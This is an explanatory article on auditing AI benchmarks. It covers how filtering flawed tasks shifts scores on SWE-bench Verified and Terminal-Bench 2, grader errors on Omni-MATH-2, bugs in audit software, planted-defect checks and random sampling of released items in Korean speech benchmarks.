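Many audits start with items that models failed. OpenAI's review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks did this, and the Jais Team audited only items that at least one strong model had missed. This saves money and finds correct answers that were rejected, but it misses wrong answers that passed.

To find undeserved passes, people need to review a random sample of passing responses by the same standard as the failures. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, but five of those passes are undeserved and ten of the 40 failures are unfair. Correcting only the unfair failures raises the score to 70%, but correcting both kinds of error gives 65%.

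Filtering can also raise scores by removing hard items. Wang and colleagues report average gains of 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 from dropping tasks with minor issues as well as major ones. The table shows the range of gains among the top 15 systems after each filter.

| Benchmark | Dropping minor and major issues | Dropping only major issues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 10.7–13.2 points | 4.1–5.3 points |
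| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5.7–14.8 points | 3.1–9.3 points |

More than half of the gain on SWE-bench Verified therefore came from dropping tasks with only minor issues. Wang and colleagues define these as tasks that a competent developer can solve with deliberate work, though some will choose a reasonable interpretation that the tests reject. Dropping them removes some difficulty as well as some unfairness.

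The published scores imply that the broader filter removed about 100 of the 500 tasks, about 36 of them for major issues. The leading system had passed about a third of the removed tasks and 91% of the rest. Among the removed tasks, it had passed about one in six of those with major issues and a little under half of those with only minor ones.

These pass rates aren't enough to tell a broken task from a hard one. If all the tasks with only minor issues were sound but hard, a little over half of the rise would come from dropping hard tasks. Reviewers confirmed 92% of the major issues found on this benchmark and 63% of the minor issues in a sample from 12 benchmarks. A less extreme assumption is that the unconfirmed findings account for a proportional share of the rise, in which case about a quarter of it would come from dropping sound tasks. That estimate could be too low, because models may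 fail a task with a real but minor flaw for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

The auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so agents' failures alone can't explain the flags. But it could still wrongly flag a hard but sound task. A useful control would be to drop the same number of unflagged tasks that people rated as similarly difficult. A rise in scores after dropping the flagged tasks would be evidence that defects were removed only if it exceeded the rise from this control.

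Changes in ranking need similar caution. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding agent Warp rose from 11th to fourth place when the filter removed tasks with either kind of issue, but fell to 15th when the filter removed only those with major issues. After the broader filter, fourth and 15th place were less than one percentage point apart, or about three tasks. The top three were the same under both filters.

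### When the judge is weaker than the models

A grader that can't follow a strong model's answers may make a sound item look defective or too hard. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) presents Omni-MATH-2, a manual revision of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician checked every problem twice. Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini then each graded answers to the 4,181 problems suited to exact-answer grading. Using GPT-5 mini instead of Omni-Judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place among the five tested models. The two graders disagreed most on the hardest problems.

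Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mainly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. That figure doesn't cover cases where both judges made the same mistake.

The manual revision, which did not check for wrong reference answers, had missed the 14 faults. One reference answer lists four pairs of positive integers for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*², but (9, 2) also works. GPT-5 gave a correct general answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the reference. Checking items on which graders disagree is therefore a good way to find defects that triage missed.

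Models' objections can also reveal flawed problems. In the original benchmark, 61 problems came from contests where they had included an image, and the image was usually missing. GPT-5 correctly responded that it lacked the information to solve 28 of them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A developer would have to read the responses to learn what was missing, because the scores alone would make the problems look hard.

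The models that a benchmark tests can also become more capable than the auditor. The auditor may then flag correct answer keys for problems it can't solve. Auditing the hardest items again with a stronger model would reveal some of these mistakes.

### Faults in the audit's own software

An audit can produce believable numbers even when its software is broken. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five types of failure from their own work with two small models and five safety benchmarks. Their audits make controlled changes to items and check whether the scores move as they should. Similar failures could occur in item triage.

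| Failure | Example from their audit | Possible equivalent in item triage |
|---|---|---|
| A change never reaches the scorer | New option labels had no effect because the scorer built its prompts in a file the team hadn't updated | The auditor receives an old version of an item |
| Faulty answer extraction | A text pattern recognised only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | A program discards badly formatted findings and keeps the items |
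| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 looked like fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | A program reads "defective" as "sound" |
| Broken pairing | Resampling original and changed items separately distorted the error bars | An analysis treats scores before and after repair as if they came from unrelated items |
| Misread metric | A model's answers didn't change with people's demographic details, which could mean a fair model or a broken benchmark | A developer takes any rise in scores as proof that the filter removed defects |

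The team introduced one scoring error while fixing another fault. The new scorer looked for two words among the 50 most likely next tokens, but on most items neither word was there, so it defaulted to the most common class. The team noticed the error only after inspecting the underlying probabilities.

This is a single case study, so it can't show how common such failures are. A reviewer could easily catch several of them by opening a few random items after each run and comparing the files the auditor received, its raw reply and the action the program recorded.

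### Planted defects and repeated runs

The developer can test the whole process at once by planting defects. They take items that experts have confirmed as sound, add a known fault to a copy of each, and mix the copies into the audit. For example, they might change an answer key from C to B, delete the sentence about refunds from a repaired shop item, or make a test require one exact error message. A fault counts as caught only if the auditor names it in the copy and doesn't report it in the original. The developer removes the faulty copies before release.

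If the auditor misses many planted defects, the triage is unsafe. Catching nearly all of them is weaker evidence that the triage is safe, because planted defects may be more obvious than natural ones. *Auditing the Audit* points out that injecting defects requires already knowing which ones to inject. Planted defects therefore can't replace human review of a random sample of the items the triage kept.

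Running the same audit twice shows which decisions depend on chance. The developer should compare the actions item by item, because two runs can each flag 50 items but have only 30 in common. People should review the items that received different actions. Stable decisions can still be wrong. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness, the judges' errors remained almost exactly as correlated as before.

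The audit needs to be recalibrated after a change of model or prompt, even if the change seems like an improvement. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72% to 69%. The developer can keep a set of human-reviewed items that nobody uses to tune the prompt, rerun the audit on that set after each change, and compare the results in each confidence band with the old ones.

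### Sampling released items in the Korean speech benchmarks

In *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of released items from the three Korean speech benchmarks named in the title, which have 12,345 items in total. The team adapted the first two from English benchmarks and built KMMAU from Korean recordings. Before translation, they used GPT-5.4 to look for wrong reference answers in the English items and a Gemini model to check each proposed correction. This process identified errors in 221 of 4,308 items (5.1%). They then used a model to translate the items and prepare them for speech synthesis, following rules developed with a Korean speaker.

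For the final check, the team randomly chose 360 released items:

- 20 from each of the nine parts of KVoiceBench,
- 20 from each of three parts of KOpenAudioBench, and
- 30 for each of the four methods used to create KMMAU items.

Four bilingual annotators who had not helped build the benchmarks reviewed the items. Two of them independently judged whether each item contained enough evidence to determine the intended answer unambiguously. An item passed only if both said yes.

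Both annotators passed 322 (91.2%) of the 353 items with complete labels. The reported agreement rate implies that they disagreed about 28 of the other 31 and both rejected only three. The share of bad items in the sample could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Under the 5% limit from the earlier threshold example, the benchmarks would pass only if both annotators had to reject an item for it to count as bad. A developer should decide before drawing the sample how to settle disagreements, perhaps by asking a third annotator.

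Sampling equally from each part helps locate problems, but it gives small parts too much weight in the overall rate. The effect seems small here, since weighting the three benchmarks by size gives a rate of 90.8%.

Translation errors were the most common specific reason for rejection, affecting ten items. The two models had checked the reference answers before translation, so they could not have found these errors. A sample from the finished benchmark can reveal faults introduced at any stage. But this sample contained only released items, so it can't show how many of the 578 source items the team had rejected were sound.

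### A public record of removals

Other people can check the triage only if they know what it changed. For each item that the triage removed or edited, the developer can publish the original text, the finding, the auditor's model and prompt version, the action taken, and whether a person approved that action. If the items must stay private, counts of removals and edits for each reason are still useful.

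Ballon and colleagues kept all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH-2, including 647 they edited. They tagged 247 as unsuitable for exact-answer grading and released a separate set without them, so other researchers can exclude different problems and recalculate the scores.

*Auditing the Audit* also recommends publishing a history of errors in the audit itself. Each entry would record how the team found the error, which results it affected, what readers would have seen, and how much the main result changed after the fix. It would also record whether an earlier repair had caused the error and whether any part of it remained unfixed.
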